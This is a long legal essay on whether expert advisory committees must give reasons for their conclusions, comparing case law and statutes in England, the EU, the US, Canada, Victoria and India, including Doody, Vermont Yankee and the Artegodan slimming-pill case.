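# The duty of expert advisory committees to give reasons for their conclusions

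## What is a duty to give reasons, and whom does it bind?

An advisory committee is a group of experts that gives its conclusion to another body, which makes the decision. Governments consult such committees on subjects such as medicines, vaccines, nuclear reactors, air quality and building projects. A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation to explain why one reached a conclusion, and the written explanation that fulfils it is called a statement of reasons. English, European Union and American law all place some version of this duty on public bodies that make decisions. The general law contains much less on whether the experts who advise those bodies must also give reasons.

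Suppose a medicines regulator asks its committee whether the benefits of a new heart drug outweigh the risks, and the committee answers "yes, by nine votes to two". The official who must decide on the licence knows what the committee advises and roughly how divided it was. She does not know what worried the two who voted no, whether the nine relied on the same trial, or whether they would still say yes for patients over eighty, whom the trial left out. If a report of liver damage arrives a week later, she cannot tell whether it undercuts the advice or the committee had already allowed for that risk.

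Without the committee's reasons, other people are worse off than she is, because she can at least telephone the chair. If the vote had gone the other way, the manufacturer would not know whether to run another trial, change the label or go to court. Patients cannot tell whether anyone weighed the side effect they have been reading about. A judge reviewing the licence cannot check whether the committee answered the question in the statute or a related one, such as whether the drug is worth its price.

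### Three duties that share a name

Discussions of "reasons" tend to conflate three duties. The committee may have a duty to explain its conclusion to the body it advises. The decision-maker may have a duty to explain its decision, usually to the people it affects. A decision-maker that goes against the advice may also have to explain why, which is known as giving reasons for departure.

An official can explain a decision without explaining why she is departing from expert advice. If she refuses the heart drug a licence because "the trial was too small", she has given a reason for the refusal but has not explained why nine experts who read the same trial thought it large enough.

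American law provides a clear example of a separate duty to explain departure from advice. Under section 1005 of the United States Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, when a presidential advisory committee publishes a report, the President or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what action he proposes or why he proposes none. That section does not require the committee to justify its recommendations. In England, the best-known example concerns prisoners with mandatory life sentences. Judges recommended a "tariff", the period a prisoner had to serve before being considered for parole, and the Home Secretary then set it. In *Doody* (1994), summarised in Oxford University Press's *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases*, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to disclose his reasoning to the prisoner, including his reasons for any departure from the judges' figure.

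The general law less often requires advisers themselves to give reasons, but it sometimes does. *Wooder v Feggetter* (2002), also in the Oxford University Press notes, concerned a patient whose doctor wanted to give him an anti-psychotic drug against his will. A second doctor agreed to the treatment, as legislation required. The Court of Appeal held that the patient ought to have the second doctor's reasons, unless giving them would be likely to cause serious harm to health. The judges based the duty on how highly the law regards interests such as personal liberty, not on the second doctor's expertise, so the case offers little support for a rule that experts in general must explain themselves.

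### Minutes, open meetings, evidence and votes

A committee can be very open and still give no reasons for its conclusions. Minutes record who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded. Open meetings let outsiders watch, disclosure of the evidence lets them read what the members read, and a vote count shows how far the members agreed. An outsider might be able to reconstruct the committee's reasoning from all this, or might find a different line of reasoning for each member. Either way, the committee has not committed itself to any of it. A member who says at a public session that the trial looked small has given her own reason, but her colleagues may have voted with her on other grounds.

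The US Federal Advisory Committee Act is the general statute on committees that advise the federal government. Its procedural rules, which appear in the United States Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), require open meetings, public access to the committee's papers, and detailed minutes with "a complete and accurate description of matters discussed and conclusions reached". They don't require the committee to explain why it reached those conclusions. The only written reasons they require are from the President or the head of an agency, who must explain any decision to close part of a meeting to the public.

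### How far a committee's conclusion binds

How much a committee's explanation matters depends on what the decision-maker may lawfully do with the conclusion. There are four possibilities, illustrated here with the example of the official and the heart drug.

| Binding force | What she may do after "yes, by nine votes to two" | Why the committee's reasons matter |
|---|---|---|
| She may ignore the conclusion | Refuse the licence as if the committee had never met | They may persuade her |
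| She must consider it | Refuse, once she has taken the advice into account | She can hardly weigh a bare vote |
| She may reject it only with reasons | Refuse, if she explains why she disagrees | She cannot answer an argument that nobody has stated |
| She must follow it | Grant the licence | The committee has in substance taken the decision, and only its reasons can explain the result |

American federal committees are at the top of this table, where advice binds least. Under section 1008 of title 5 of the United States Code, their functions are "solely" advisory and the President or a federal officer makes every decision, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. The duty to report to Congress on a presidential committee's recommendations is a weak form of the rule that a decision-maker may reject advice only with reasons, because the explanation goes to Congress,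 perhaps a year later, and the people the recommendation concerned have no claim to it under that provision. *Doody* applied a much stronger form of the rule, since the prisoner himself could demand the explanation and use it in court.

The second doctor's decision in *Wooder* was binding, but only in one direction. The first doctor could not treat the patient without the second doctor's agreement, though he was not obliged to treat once he had it. Many approvals work this way. The reasons for granting them deserve as much attention as the reasons for refusing them, because approval removes the last legal obstacle.

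### Judicial review and remittal

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was right. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, a guide for the public in England and Wales, describes it as a challenge to how a body made its decision. The judge will not substitute her own preferred decision, and the body may be free to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. A court reviewing the heart-drug licence would therefore examine whether the regulator asked the right question, considered what the law required it to consider and ignored what the law required it to ignore. It would not judge the drug itself. Without the regulator's reasons, the court would have little evidence of how the regulator reached its decision.

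But withholding reasons does not always protect a decision-maker. In *Padfield* (1968), a minister had refused to refer milk producers' complaints to a committee of investigation. The House of Lords accepted that if all the apparent reasons favour one decision and the minister makes the opposite one without explanation, a court may infer that he had no good reason.

When a court finds a decision unlawful, it will often quash the decision and order remittal, which sends the matter back to the body that dealt with it. Dobson (2007) describes a case in which this happened in *The age of reasons*. London's fire authority had dismissed several fire-fighters for reasons that included using their positions for private gain, and its disciplinary and appeals committee had upheld the dismissals. The fire-fighters appealed to the Secretary of State. Officials unanimously recommended rejecting the appeals,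 but a junior minister, acting for the Secretary of State, substituted lighter penalties. The explanation in each case noted the man's service record and stated that "in the interests of justice" dismissal was too harsh.

After the authority applied for judicial review, the government offered a fuller explanation, but it came a year after the decisions and no contemporaneous record supported it. Mr Justice Stanley Burnton called the original phrase about justice "wholly uninformative", because anyone could see from the lighter penalty that the minister thought dismissal too harsh, but the authority did not know why. He did not doubt the witness's honesty, but he could not be sure that the reasons in the fuller explanation were those on which the minister had acted, so he declined to accept them as a justification of the original decisions. He quashed the decisions and sent the appeals back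 to the Secretary of State to determine afresh, without deciding himself whether the fire-fighters should lose their jobs.

### The general rule in England

English common law, which is judge-made, imposes no general duty to give reasons. The fullest recent statement of this position is in *Yonggao Pan v Minister of National Security (Trinidad and Tobago)* (2024), decided by the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from a number of Commonwealth countries. Its decisions are persuasive in English courts but not ordinarily binding. Lady Simler's judgment, however, drew directly on English authority, including *Doody*, and 11KBW, a London barristers' chambers, has since set out her account of the duty in its notes on local-government law.

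Mr Pan, a Chinese civil engineer, had lived in Trinidad and Tobago since 2006. In December 2019 the police arrested him and charged him with fraud, which he denies. The following March the Minister of National Security signed an order to deport him. The order was a standard form that listed the provisions of the Immigration Act the minister relied on but did not describe the facts. Mr Pan asked for a statement of reasons. The minister answered that the form already contained them.

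Lady Simler started from the position that there is no universal duty to give reasons. A local statute allowed people to request reasons for decisions that affected them, but she declined to read it as creating a right to reasons in every case, because that could "cause chaos in routine administrative decision-making". She added that courts have recognised "many circumstances" in which procedural fairness requires reasons for a person harmed by a decision, even where the statute is silent. The usual test is whether that person needs the reasons to make effective use of the right to seek judicial review. A claimant can seek review solely on the ground of a failure to give reasons. If a body gives reasons without having a duty to do so, the court judges them by the same standards as reasons given under a duty.

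Mr Pan still lost. The minister had conceded that fairness required reasons, and the Privy Council found the form sufficient. Two of the grounds on it, that Mr Pan had been in prison and that he had stayed after his permit ran out, were yes-or-no questions of fact that he could answer himself and that required no evaluative judgment. Lady Simler thought that the minister could have said more about a third ground, breach of the conditions of his stay, if it had stood alone, but Mr Pan already knew the basis for it from a related decision. The court set no uniform standard, but its justifications for accepting brief reasons mostly do not apply when a committee advises on a heart drug. Whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks is entirely an evaluative judgment, and the person affected cannot work out the answer from what he already knows.

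An older case, *Institute of Dental Surgery* (1994), is closer to expert committees. A college challenged the rating that a funding council had given its research, on which its grant depended. The council gave no reasons, and the court held that it did not have to. Mr Justice Sedley distinguished decisions whose nature and impact routinely call for reasons from those that call for them only when something about the particular result needs explaining. He put the research rating in the second group and found the college's result not strange enough to require reasons. The result in *Cunningham* (1992) did need explaining, because an appeal board had awarded an unfairly dismissed prison officer less than half of what an employment tribunal would have given him, without saying why.

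Sedley also gave arguments for and against requiring reasons, in a passage that Dobson reproduces. The requirement may focus decision-makers on the right questions. The reasons may then show the recipient that the decision-makers addressed those questions, or else reveal a flaw that a court can correct. But the requirement may also burden decision-makers, make a divided body falsely appear unanimous, demand explanations of value judgments that are hard to put into words, and encourage quarrelsome readers to search the reasons for grounds to challenge the decision.

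The worry about burden, which lies behind Lady Simler's "chaos", has weakened. Paul Daly argues in *The Reasons for Reasons*, on his blog Administrative Law Matters, that technology has made reasons so easy to produce that the fear of overloading administrators is now suspect, though he adds that template reasons defeat much of the purpose. The worry was never strong for expert committees, because a committee on heart drugs may reach only a handful of conclusions in a year, while an immigration department decides thousands of cases. For expert committees, Sedley's points about divided bodies and inexpressible judgments are harder to answer.

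Joanna Bell's *Reason-Giving in Administrative Law* examined 119 court challenges from 2014 to 2018 and found that English public bodies rarely refused outright to give reasons. This suggests that most claimants had received some reasons and were challenging their quality. In her summary for I-CONnect, a public-law blog, Bell describes how the courts widened the circumstances in which reasons are required during the 1990s but have since declined to go as far as a general duty.

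### The European Union and the United States

The European Union's treaties impose a general duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, *Institutional and Financial Provisions*) requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. The Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012) makes the administration's obligation to give reasons for its decisions part of the right to good administration. In a dispute over energy-market rules for Estonia, the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* confirmed that the reasons must let those concerned understand the measure and let the court review it, but that an institution need not address every relevant point of fact and law.

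The duty under Article 296 falls on the institution that adopts the act. Where the Treaties require an expert or political opinion beforehand, the act must "refer to" that opinion. The article does not require the institution to explain any disagreement with the opinion, or the body that gave the opinion to provide reasons for it.

American law reaches much the same result through judicial review. Courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the Supreme Court has long read those words as requiring reasoned decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts it found to the choice it made. The court judges the action only on the grounds the agency invoked and may not supply a better reason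 of its own. If the explanation is inadequate, the court will typically order a remand (the American term for remittal) or set the decision aside. How strictly judges should review agency action is disputed. Bolinder (2026) argues from the history of this review for light scrutiny, under which a reasonable decision stands if the agency has reasonably explained it.

Under the general rule in each of the three systems, a purely advisory committee does not have to explain its conclusion. The main American statute on judicial review covers only "final agency action", which has to settle rights or carry legal consequences. The Congressional Research Service gives an agency's recommendation to the President as an example of what may fall outside the statute. A committee's vote on a heart drug would probably fall outside for the same reason, since the regulator remains free to disregard it. A claimant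 who wants the committee's explanation has to find a statute addressed to the committee or show that the decision-maker's own reasons are inadequate without it.

The question also arises in AI, where developers have begun to ask internal safety boards and outside reviewers to approve new models before release. Their approval can consist of nothing more than a vote count, such as nine to two. Many of these bodies are private, and the general duties described here bind public authorities. Any obligation on those private bodies to explain an approval therefore has to come from a specific statute, a contract or the developer's own policy.

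## When does the law require an advisory committee to explain its conclusions?

Legislators sometimes require the committee itself to give reasons. If the experts who voted nine to two for the heart drug had sat at the European Medicines Agency, they would have had to explain their conclusion in writing. The Agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use assesses applications to sell medicines throughout the European Union, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise the medicines. Article 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) requires the Agency to send the committee's final opinion to the Commission, the member states and the applicant, with a report "stating the reasons for its conclusions".

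The committee must explain both favourable and unfavourable opinions. An applicant who objects to an opinion can ask for a re-examination, and the committee must then annex its reasons to the final opinion. Because the committee must put its reasons in writing, the Commission can address them directly. The Commission may depart from the advice, but it must attach to its draft decision "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences".

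The EU has just replaced this law. According to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*, the Official Journal published the new legislation on 3 December 2026, and it enters into force on 23 December, but most provisions apply only from December 2028. The 2004 rules on the committee's opinions remain in use until then. The compromise text behind the reform keeps the committee's duty to give reasons in nearly identical words, along with the Commission's duty to explain a departure from the committee's opinion. Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the final legislation carries forward the agreed framework. The compromise text also requires a favourable opinion to include, where relevant, reasoning on whether the medicine meets the legal criteria for an unmet medical need. The reform cuts the committee's assessment period from 210 days to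 180.

### Committees that must explain, and committees that must only publish

Another group of EU committees advises the Commission on consumer safety, public health and the environment, including the safety of ingredients in cosmetics. Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 September 2008 setting up an advisory structure* (2008) required the Commission to publish the committees' opinions, agendas and minutes without undue delay, and to publish minority opinions under the names of the members who held them. The article did not require the committees to give reasons. A scientific opinion on a hair dye, for example, will almost inevitably include some reasons, but a court could not use Article 16 to decide whether they were sufficient.

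The Commission adopted a replacement on 7 August 2015 for the sake of "clarity and rationality", as CosmeticOBS's *The SCCS at the time of renewal* reported at the time. The replacement did not appear in the Official Journal until May 2024, as the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1514* (2024), and it is still in force. In an explanatory note on the 2015 decision, the Commission said it had merged two of the committees, abolished a pool of outside advisers and lengthened members' terms from three years to five.

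Canadian law states the requirement more directly. Review panels hold hearings on large projects such as mines and dams and then report to the government, which decides. Section 34 of the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act of 1992 required a panel's report to set out its "rationale, conclusions and recommendations". Parliament has replaced that Act twice, but section 51 of the present law, the Impact Assessment Act of 2019, still requires all three. Because the rationale is a separate item, a panel cannot satisfy the section by stating its conclusions at greater length. In the 2008 *Kearl* case, the Federal Court enforced the requirement against a panel that had found an oil-sands mine acceptable.

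In the Australian state of Victoria, panels of doctors answer medical questions in disputes over injured workers' compensation. A court might ask a panel whether a warehouse worker's back condition results from his job. Section 68 of the Accident Compensation Act 1985 requires the panel to certify its opinion and provide "a written statement of reasons for that opinion". The court must then accept the opinion as final. A 2013 Act imposes the same duty for more recent injuries. The panel must give reasons whichever side its opinion favours.

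American research ethics boards have a narrower duty, which requires them to give reasons only when they reject a study. One of these boards must normally approve a federally funded study on human subjects before a university can run it. Section 46.109 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the board to notify the investigator of its decision in writing. If the board rejects the study, the notice must include "a statement of the reasons for its decision", and the investigator must have a chance to respond.

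The Federal Advisory Committee Act, as already described, requires records and openness but no reasons. The table sets these provisions side by side.

| Committee | Legal text and operative words | Must it explain approvals or refusals? | Effect of its conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicines committee | European Parliament and Council, Article 9: "stating the reasons for its conclusions" | Both | The Commission may depart from it, with reasons |
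| EU scientific committees under the 2008 decision | European Commission, Article 16: publication of opinions, "including the minority opinions" | Article 16 requires publication only | Advice |
| Canadian review panels | 1992 Act, section 34, and 2019 Act, section 51: "rationale, conclusions and recommendations" | Both | Advice that the government must consider |
| Victorian medical panels | Accident Compensation Act 1985, section 68: "a written statement of reasons for that opinion" | Every opinion | Courts must accept it |
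| US research ethics boards | 45 CFR 46.109: "a statement of the reasons for its decision" | Refusals | A refusal is final, but the institution may still stop an approved study |
| US federal advisory committees | Federal Advisory Committee Act: minutes of "matters discussed and conclusions reached" | Neither | Advice, unless another law provides otherwise |

### Why refusals get more explanation than approvals

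The usual argument for explaining refusals starts with the applicant's interests. An investigator loses something when the board rejects her study, and she can use its reasons to redesign the study or contest the decision. Investigators whose studies are approved seldom want to know how the board decided. A rejection is also final within the institution, because university officials may block a study that the board has approved but may not approve one that it has refused.

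Leaving approvals unexplained is a problem because an approval exposes other people to risk. Suppose the board approves a trial of a drug that has damaged the livers of some animals. The consent form will describe the liver damage to volunteers but not explain why the board thought the risk acceptable, and section 46.109 gives them no right to find out. The rules on record-keeping also require less explanation for approvals. A board's minutes must give the basis for requiring changes to a study or disapproving it, and must summarise the discussion of disputed issues. If nobody on the board raised a dispute, the minutes of an approval may contain almost no reasoning.

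In English planning law, a local authority that refuses planning permission must give full reasons. From 2003 it also had to summarise its reasons for granting permission, but the government removed that general requirement in 2013. Judges have since restored part of it. In *Oakley* (2017), the Court of Appeal required a council to explain why it had approved a football stadium on protected land against its own officers' advice. Later that year, in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent*, the Supreme Court upheld a Court of Appeal order quashing permission for a large housing development in an area of outstanding natural beauty, because the council had not adequately explained its approval. The councils in these cases were decision-makers, so neither judgment puts a duty on advisers. But the judges accepted that people who live with the consequences of an approval may need reasons as much as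 an applicant who is refused.

The European Parliament and Council's 2004 rules on medicines require reasons to be published whether an application is approved, refused or withdrawn. Information about every refusal, including the reasons, must be public. After an approval, the Agency must publish the committee's assessment report and its reasons for favouring the drug, without any commercially confidential information, and a summary that the public can understand. A company that foresees a refusal can withdraw its application before the committee gives an opinion, but it must tell the Agency why, and the Agency must publish that explanation and the assessment report, if there is one.

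### Indian courts and the Expert Appraisal Committee

Indian courts have required an expert committee to explain why it recommended approving a project, under legislation that left some doubt about whether it had to. Under the environment ministry's 2006 notification, large projects need environmental clearance. The developer prepares an impact assessment, and for most of these projects the authorities hold a public hearing and collect objections. The Expert Appraisal Committee then studies the file and recommends that the ministry grant clearance or reject the application, "together with reasons for the same". One could read that phrase as applying only to rejections.

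The committee's recommendation carries more weight than ordinary advice because the notification provides that the ministry "shall normally accept" it. If the ministry disagrees, it must send the matter back to the committee and state its reasons.

*Utkarsh Mandal* (2009), in the Delhi High Court, concerned clearance for a mine in Goa. Local people had objected at the public hearing, and the committee had recommended the project without showing how it had assessed their objections. The notification made the hearing compulsory, and the committee was responsible for evaluating what people said there. The judges reasoned that the committee therefore had to show that it had considered the objections and the developer's response, and explain why it accepted or rejected them. Without that explanation, the decision could be challenged on the ground that the committee had not applied its mind to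 the material.

The committee could not satisfy this duty by explaining in general terms why the mine was acceptable, because the objectors were entitled to see how it had dealt with their own points. But the duty came from a compulsory hearing and the delegation of a particular task, so the judgment is less useful to someone seeking reasons from a committee that has held no hearing and received no objections.

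Ten years later the Supreme Court considered a new airport at Mopa, also in Goa. In *Hanuman Laxman Aroskar* (2019), it found that the developer had left important environmental features out of its application and that the committee had failed to examine the project properly. The court held that the committee must record the specific reasons for recommending clearance, and gave two grounds beyond the wording of the notification. First, the ministry normally accepts the committee's recommendation, which makes the committee's role crucial. Second, people can appeal against a clearance to the National Green Tribunal, a specialist environmental court, which needs the committee's reasons to test the decision.

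The second ground is that an approval needs reasons just as a refusal does, because opponents of the project can appeal. The Supreme Court suspended the clearance and told the committee to reconsider. After a better examination of the project, the committee recommended the airport again, with further conditions. The court lifted the suspension in January 2020, and the airport went ahead despite the objections.

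### The reactor committee's "other problems"

American courts have considered almost the same question and reached the opposite answer. The dispute began in January 1969, when the utility Consumers Power applied for a permit to build two nuclear reactors at Midland, Michigan. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, had to obtain a review from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of distinguished experts in atomic energy. The committee's evaluation became part of the public record of the application.

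The committee's reports on Midland discussed specific problems and recommended solutions. They also referred to more general "other problems," which the committee thought the industry should resolve at Midland and all other projects. The reports did not describe those problems.

Two groups of opponents joined the proceedings. One, known as Saginaw, sent the committee more than 300 written questions, tried to question its chairman under oath and asked for its documents. The Licensing Board, the three-member body that heard the application, turned down all these requests. After further hearings it granted the permit, and the Commission's appeal board upheld the decision.

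Saginaw and others went to the federal Court of Appeals in Washington, which ruled for them in *Aeschliman* (1976). Most of the case concerned other matters, such as whether the Commission should have considered energy conservation as an alternative to building the plant. The court reasoned that Congress wanted the safety committee's report published so that "all concerned" would learn of the safety or possible hazards of a reactor. A member of the public who read that there were "other problems" would learn only that something was wrong. The court said the committee should therefore have added a short explanation that a layman could understand, with references to the earlier reports that covered the problems in detail.

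The court held that the Licensing Board should, on its own initiative, have sent the report back to the committee for an explanation. The court did not want opponents to get that explanation by cross-examining individual members. Asking the whole committee had an advantage, since one member's answers under oath might not have represented her colleagues' view.

In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeals' judgment on Midland, which it considered together with a case about a reactor in Vermont. Justice Rehnquist, writing for all seven justices who took part, disagreed with the Court of Appeals on almost every step (opinion reproduced on FindLaw).

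He reasoned first that the committee existed mainly to give the Commission technical advice. Congress had thought publication important, but informing the public was secondary. He concluded that the public needed to know the committee's position on the reactor's safety and the reasons for it, but did not need a full technical account of every aspect of nuclear energy in every report.

The committee's earlier reports were also open to the public in the Commission's public-documents room, and soon after the Licensing Board's decision the committee listed its general safety concerns. Rehnquist also thought it significant that "not one member of the supposedly uncomprehending public" had asked for the remand, which the lower court had ordered for the public's benefit.

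Rehnquist also found "absolutely nothing in the relevant statutes" to support what the Court of Appeals had done. In his view, the Commission might be able to send a report back for clarification, but a court could not order it to do so or require the committee to explain each general concern in lay terms. Finally, he said the outcome "borders on the Kafkaesque". The application had gone through years of review and 14 days of hearings, and the Court of Appeals had undone the result seven years after the application because one report mentioned problems that other public reports discussed.

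These points vary in strength. The list of safety concerns appeared after the Licensing Board had decided, so no one could use it at the hearing. The remark that no member of the public had asked for a remand is true but a little unfair to Saginaw, which had tried three other ways to get the committee to explain itself and failed each time. The existence of the earlier reports is a stronger point, although the Court of Appeals had asked for references to them because a reader of the Midland reports could not tell where to look.

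The two courts also differed over what needed explaining. Rehnquist's view was roughly that if the "other problems" affected every large reactor, the committee could reasonably leave them to reports on reactors in general and confine its Midland reports to what was special about Midland. But a problem common to all reactors still matters to someone living near this one. If the committee thought the plant acceptable only on the assumption that somebody would solve those problems, they were part of its conclusion about Midland, and the reader needed to know what they were. Rehnquist himself described the report as conveying the committee's position and its reasons, which leaves room for that argument, but he did not pursue it.

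The main holding of *Vermont Yankee* is that courts may not impose procedures on an agency beyond those that Congress or the agency has chosen, unless the Constitution or extremely compelling circumstances demand it. A duty on advisers to give reasons is such an extra procedure. The agency must still explain its own decision. In the Vermont half of the case, the Supreme Court sent a rule about nuclear waste back to the Court of Appeals to decide whether the agency's record justified it, and repeated that an agency's decision must be judged on the explanation the agency gave at the time. An American court can therefore set aside a decision that rests on unexplained advice if the agency's own explanation is inadequate as a result, but it will struggle to make the advisers give fuller reasons.

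### Academic judgement in England

English judges can require reasons as a matter of fairness even when no statute does, which is how the patient in *Wooder* obtained the second doctor's reasons. *Institute of Dental Surgery* (1994), the case about the low research rating, limits this duty for expert panels. Academics had set the rating after reading the college's submission and comparing it with others in the field. Mr Justice Sedley accepted that the rating mattered a good deal to the college, but held that fairness alone does not require reasons when the challenge is to "no more than an informed exercise of academic judgment".

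The funding council had been open about its criteria and procedure beforehand, and the panel then had to place each department on a scale. Part of Sedley's argument was that a written explanation might add little to the grade, because a panel might be able to say only that the work seemed to it to be of that standard.

The weak point is his exception for surprising results. The college could not easily show that its grade was surprising without knowing how the panel had reached it, and the judges admitted that they lacked the expertise to tell whether the grade was odd. This makes an expert panel's conclusion hardest to question when outsiders understand it least. In *Cunningham*, by contrast, a lawyer could see at a glance that the prison officer's award was too low by comparing it with a tariff of sorts.

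Later judges have kept the case but narrowed its practical reach. In *Asha Foundation* (2003), a charity that had failed to win lottery money wanted to know why the commissioners preferred other projects. The Court of Appeal accepted a very short explanation. Lord Woolf pointed out that the commissioners might each have had different preferences among the competing applications, and that a detailed comparison would be hard to write. Unlike the dental college, though, the charity had received a reason. In *Oakley*, the Court of Appeal later described a trend towards requiring reasons, but confirmed that there is no general duty to give them.

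Sedley's result is harder to defend under the test in *Pan*, which is whether a person needs the reasons in order to use the right to judicial review. A college with an unexplained grade cannot tell whether the panel misread its submission or counted the wrong publications, and either mistake might give it grounds for review. A court today could still side with the panel because the criteria were open or because the panel had so many departments to grade, but those arguments are specific to that exercise and would not apply to a committee that spends two days on one heart drug.

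### What codes of practice ask for

Where the law does not require reasons, a government may still tell its committees to explain their conclusions. In Britain, the epidemic of BSE, or "mad cow disease", prompted this. In 1989 a working party of scientists led by Sir Richard Southwood advised ministers that the risk to people from infected cattle was remote. It also recommended keeping certain offal out of baby food, without properly explaining why babies needed protection that adults did not. For years, officials and ministers quoted the word "remote" as though the scientists had settled the question. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from BSE.

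The public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, concluded that expert committees should give advice in terms that lay people could understand and should state the uncertainties. It also concluded that government departments should keep enough expertise to evaluate both the advice and the reasoning behind it. Departments can evaluate the reasoning only if the committee gives it. In 1989, a civil servant with a doctorate in neuropathology could have asked useful questions about baby food, but only if she had noticed that the committee's report did not explain the distinction.

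Under the Government Office for Science's code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils, as revised in 2021, committees should be able to show how they reached their advice and should be open about uncertainty. The chair should make sure that members explore any significant disagreement, and if they cannot resolve it, the committee should report it accurately. This guidance applies whatever the committee recommends, including when its conclusion is reassuring.

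The code is guidance, so a committee that ignores it has not broken a statute. But English courts sometimes hold public bodies to their published policies unless there is a good reason to depart from them, so a committee's commitment to follow the code might give a claimant some help. The main sanction is that the department can ask for a better report. In *Vermont Yankee* the Supreme Court thought that the Atomic Energy Commission might have been able to do the same.

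### What triggers the duty

In these examples, the duty might arise because the committee's conclusion binds someone, because it harms an identifiable person, because a statute requires a report, or because the public record would otherwise be inadequate. None of these conditions explains all the results.

Whether a committee's conclusions are binding does not fully explain when the law requires reasons. Binding effect is a good argument for requiring them, because if the committee makes the final decision, nobody else can supply them. That argument fits the Victorian medical panels, the ethics board that rejects a study and the second doctor in *Wooder*. But Canadian review panels and the EU medicines committee must give reasons even though their conclusions bind nobody. The academics in *Institute of Dental Surgery* had no such duty, although they largely determined what the college would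 be paid.

A test of harm to an identifiable person explains most of the English cases and the American rule on ethics boards. It does not explain why the dental college lost its case, since the college was identifiable and had suffered financially. A larger defect is that the test overlooks approvals, which may harm people who cannot yet be identified. An ethics board cannot name the volunteers in next year's trial, and the reactor committee could not have listed everyone whom an accident at Midland might harm. The Indian Supreme Court avoided this problem by asking who could appeal against the clearance, which let it protect people who had never appeared before the committee.

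A statutory duty to report does not necessarily let a court demand a fuller explanation. The reactor committee in *Vermont Yankee* had such a duty, and Rehnquist assumed that it would give reasons for its position, but he found no provision that allowed a court to insist on clearer ones. *Kearl* differs largely because of the wording of the legislation. Canada's legislation required the panel's report to include its rationale, so the Federal Court could enforce that requirement.

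The state of the public record best explains why the objectors to the Goa mine succeeded and the opponents of Midland failed. Nobody could discover what the Goa committee thought of the objections, whereas a persistent reader could have tracked down the earlier reports on Midland. An inadequate record would still not have been enough for the Midland opponents, because the Supreme Court also held that judges had no power to send the committee's report back. The dental college had no record of the panel's reasoning and received no reasons either.

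Express words in legislation are by far the most reliable source of a duty to give reasons, and they can cover approvals as well as refusals. Without them, a claimant's best chance is where the law gives the committee a specific job, such as answering objections, and the decision-maker adopts the committee's answer instead of working out its own. A court reviewing that decision has only the committee's reasoning to examine. Most advisory committees are not in this position, because an official at least nominally reconsiders the question after they have finished, and English and American courts generally expect that official to give the explanation.

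## How much must the experts say, and what happens if they say too little?

Legislators who require a committee to give reasons rarely specify how detailed the reasons must be. A committee could claim to comply in one sentence, so judges have had to decide how much is enough. Two of the fullest answers come from a European case about slimming pills and an Australian case about an injured neck. Neither court expected the experts to write like judges, but the courts disagreed on whether a committee must respond to other experts who reached a different conclusion.

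### The slimming pills

For many years doctors in several European countries prescribed amphetamine-like pills that make obese patients feel full sooner. In 1995 Germany asked the forerunner of today's EU medicines committee to examine the pills, because the German regulator suspected that they caused a rare and often fatal form of high blood pressure in the lungs. The committee reported in July 1996. It found that patients lost 2 to 5 kilograms on average, that nobody had shown a long-term benefit, and that the weight came back as soon as treatment stopped. It still thought the benefits outweighed the risks, provided that doctors prescribed the pills only to obese patients whom dieting had not helped, and for no more than three months. The Commission had the prescribing information changed accordingly.

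Three years later the committee changed its mind. It had reopened the question after Belgium reported heart-valve disorders in patients who took a related drug, some of them in combination with two of the pills. It found no solid evidence that the pills themselves damaged heart valves. But in August 1999 it recommended withdrawing them, reasoning that a treatment for obesity had to produce a significant loss of weight lasting at least a year. It cited its own guidance note and three sets of medical guidelines from Britain and America. Four dissenting members wanted to suspend the licences instead and have longer trials carried out. They pointed out that no significant new safety concern had emerged since 1996. In March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the licences, citing the committee's scientific conclusions as justification, and the manufacturers sued.

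The standard for the committee's reasons comes from *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), a judgment of the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), which hears companies' challenges to the Commission. The judges first explained why they could examine the committee's opinion even though it did not bind the Commission. The Commission cannot assess a drug scientifically, so the law makes it consult people who can. If their opinion is unlawful, the Commission's decision is unlawful too. A manufacturer can therefore have the decision overturned by showing a legal fault in the advice, which the Supreme Court did not allow the opponents of the Midland reactors to do.

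Under paragraph 200 of the judgment (numbered 201 in some online copies), the judges check whether the committee functioned properly, whether its opinion is consistent and whether it contains a sufficient statement of reasons. They do not substitute their own view of the science. The opinion must let a reader find out what considerations it is based on, and must show "a comprehensible link" between the medical or scientific findings and the conclusions. The committee must also refer to the main reports and expert opinions on which it relies. If its conclusions differ significantly from those in the expert reports the companies supplied, it must explain why. The court called this obligation "particularly strict" where the science is uncertain.

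The committee's opinions on the slimming pills seem to have met that test or come close. Anyone could follow the argument that the pills were ineffective because an obesity treatment has to work for a year and they had shown only modest short-term results. The committee also addressed the main new study of one of the pills, rejecting it partly because only 29 patients had taken the drug and a quarter of the participants had dropped out.

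The manufacturers won anyway, because the committee's argument was clear enough for the judges to see its flaws. The Commission confirmed to the court that the committee had relied on the same data as in 1996. Only medical opinion about what an obesity treatment should achieve had changed, and the directive did not allow an authority to withdraw a licence on that basis unless the change was based on new data. The judges also could not find the one-year rule in the guidelines in the form the committee had applied. They annulled the decisions for the manufacturers' products. If the committee had written only that the balance of benefits and risks was now unfavourable, the manufacturers would have had to guess that it had applied a new criterion to old evidence.

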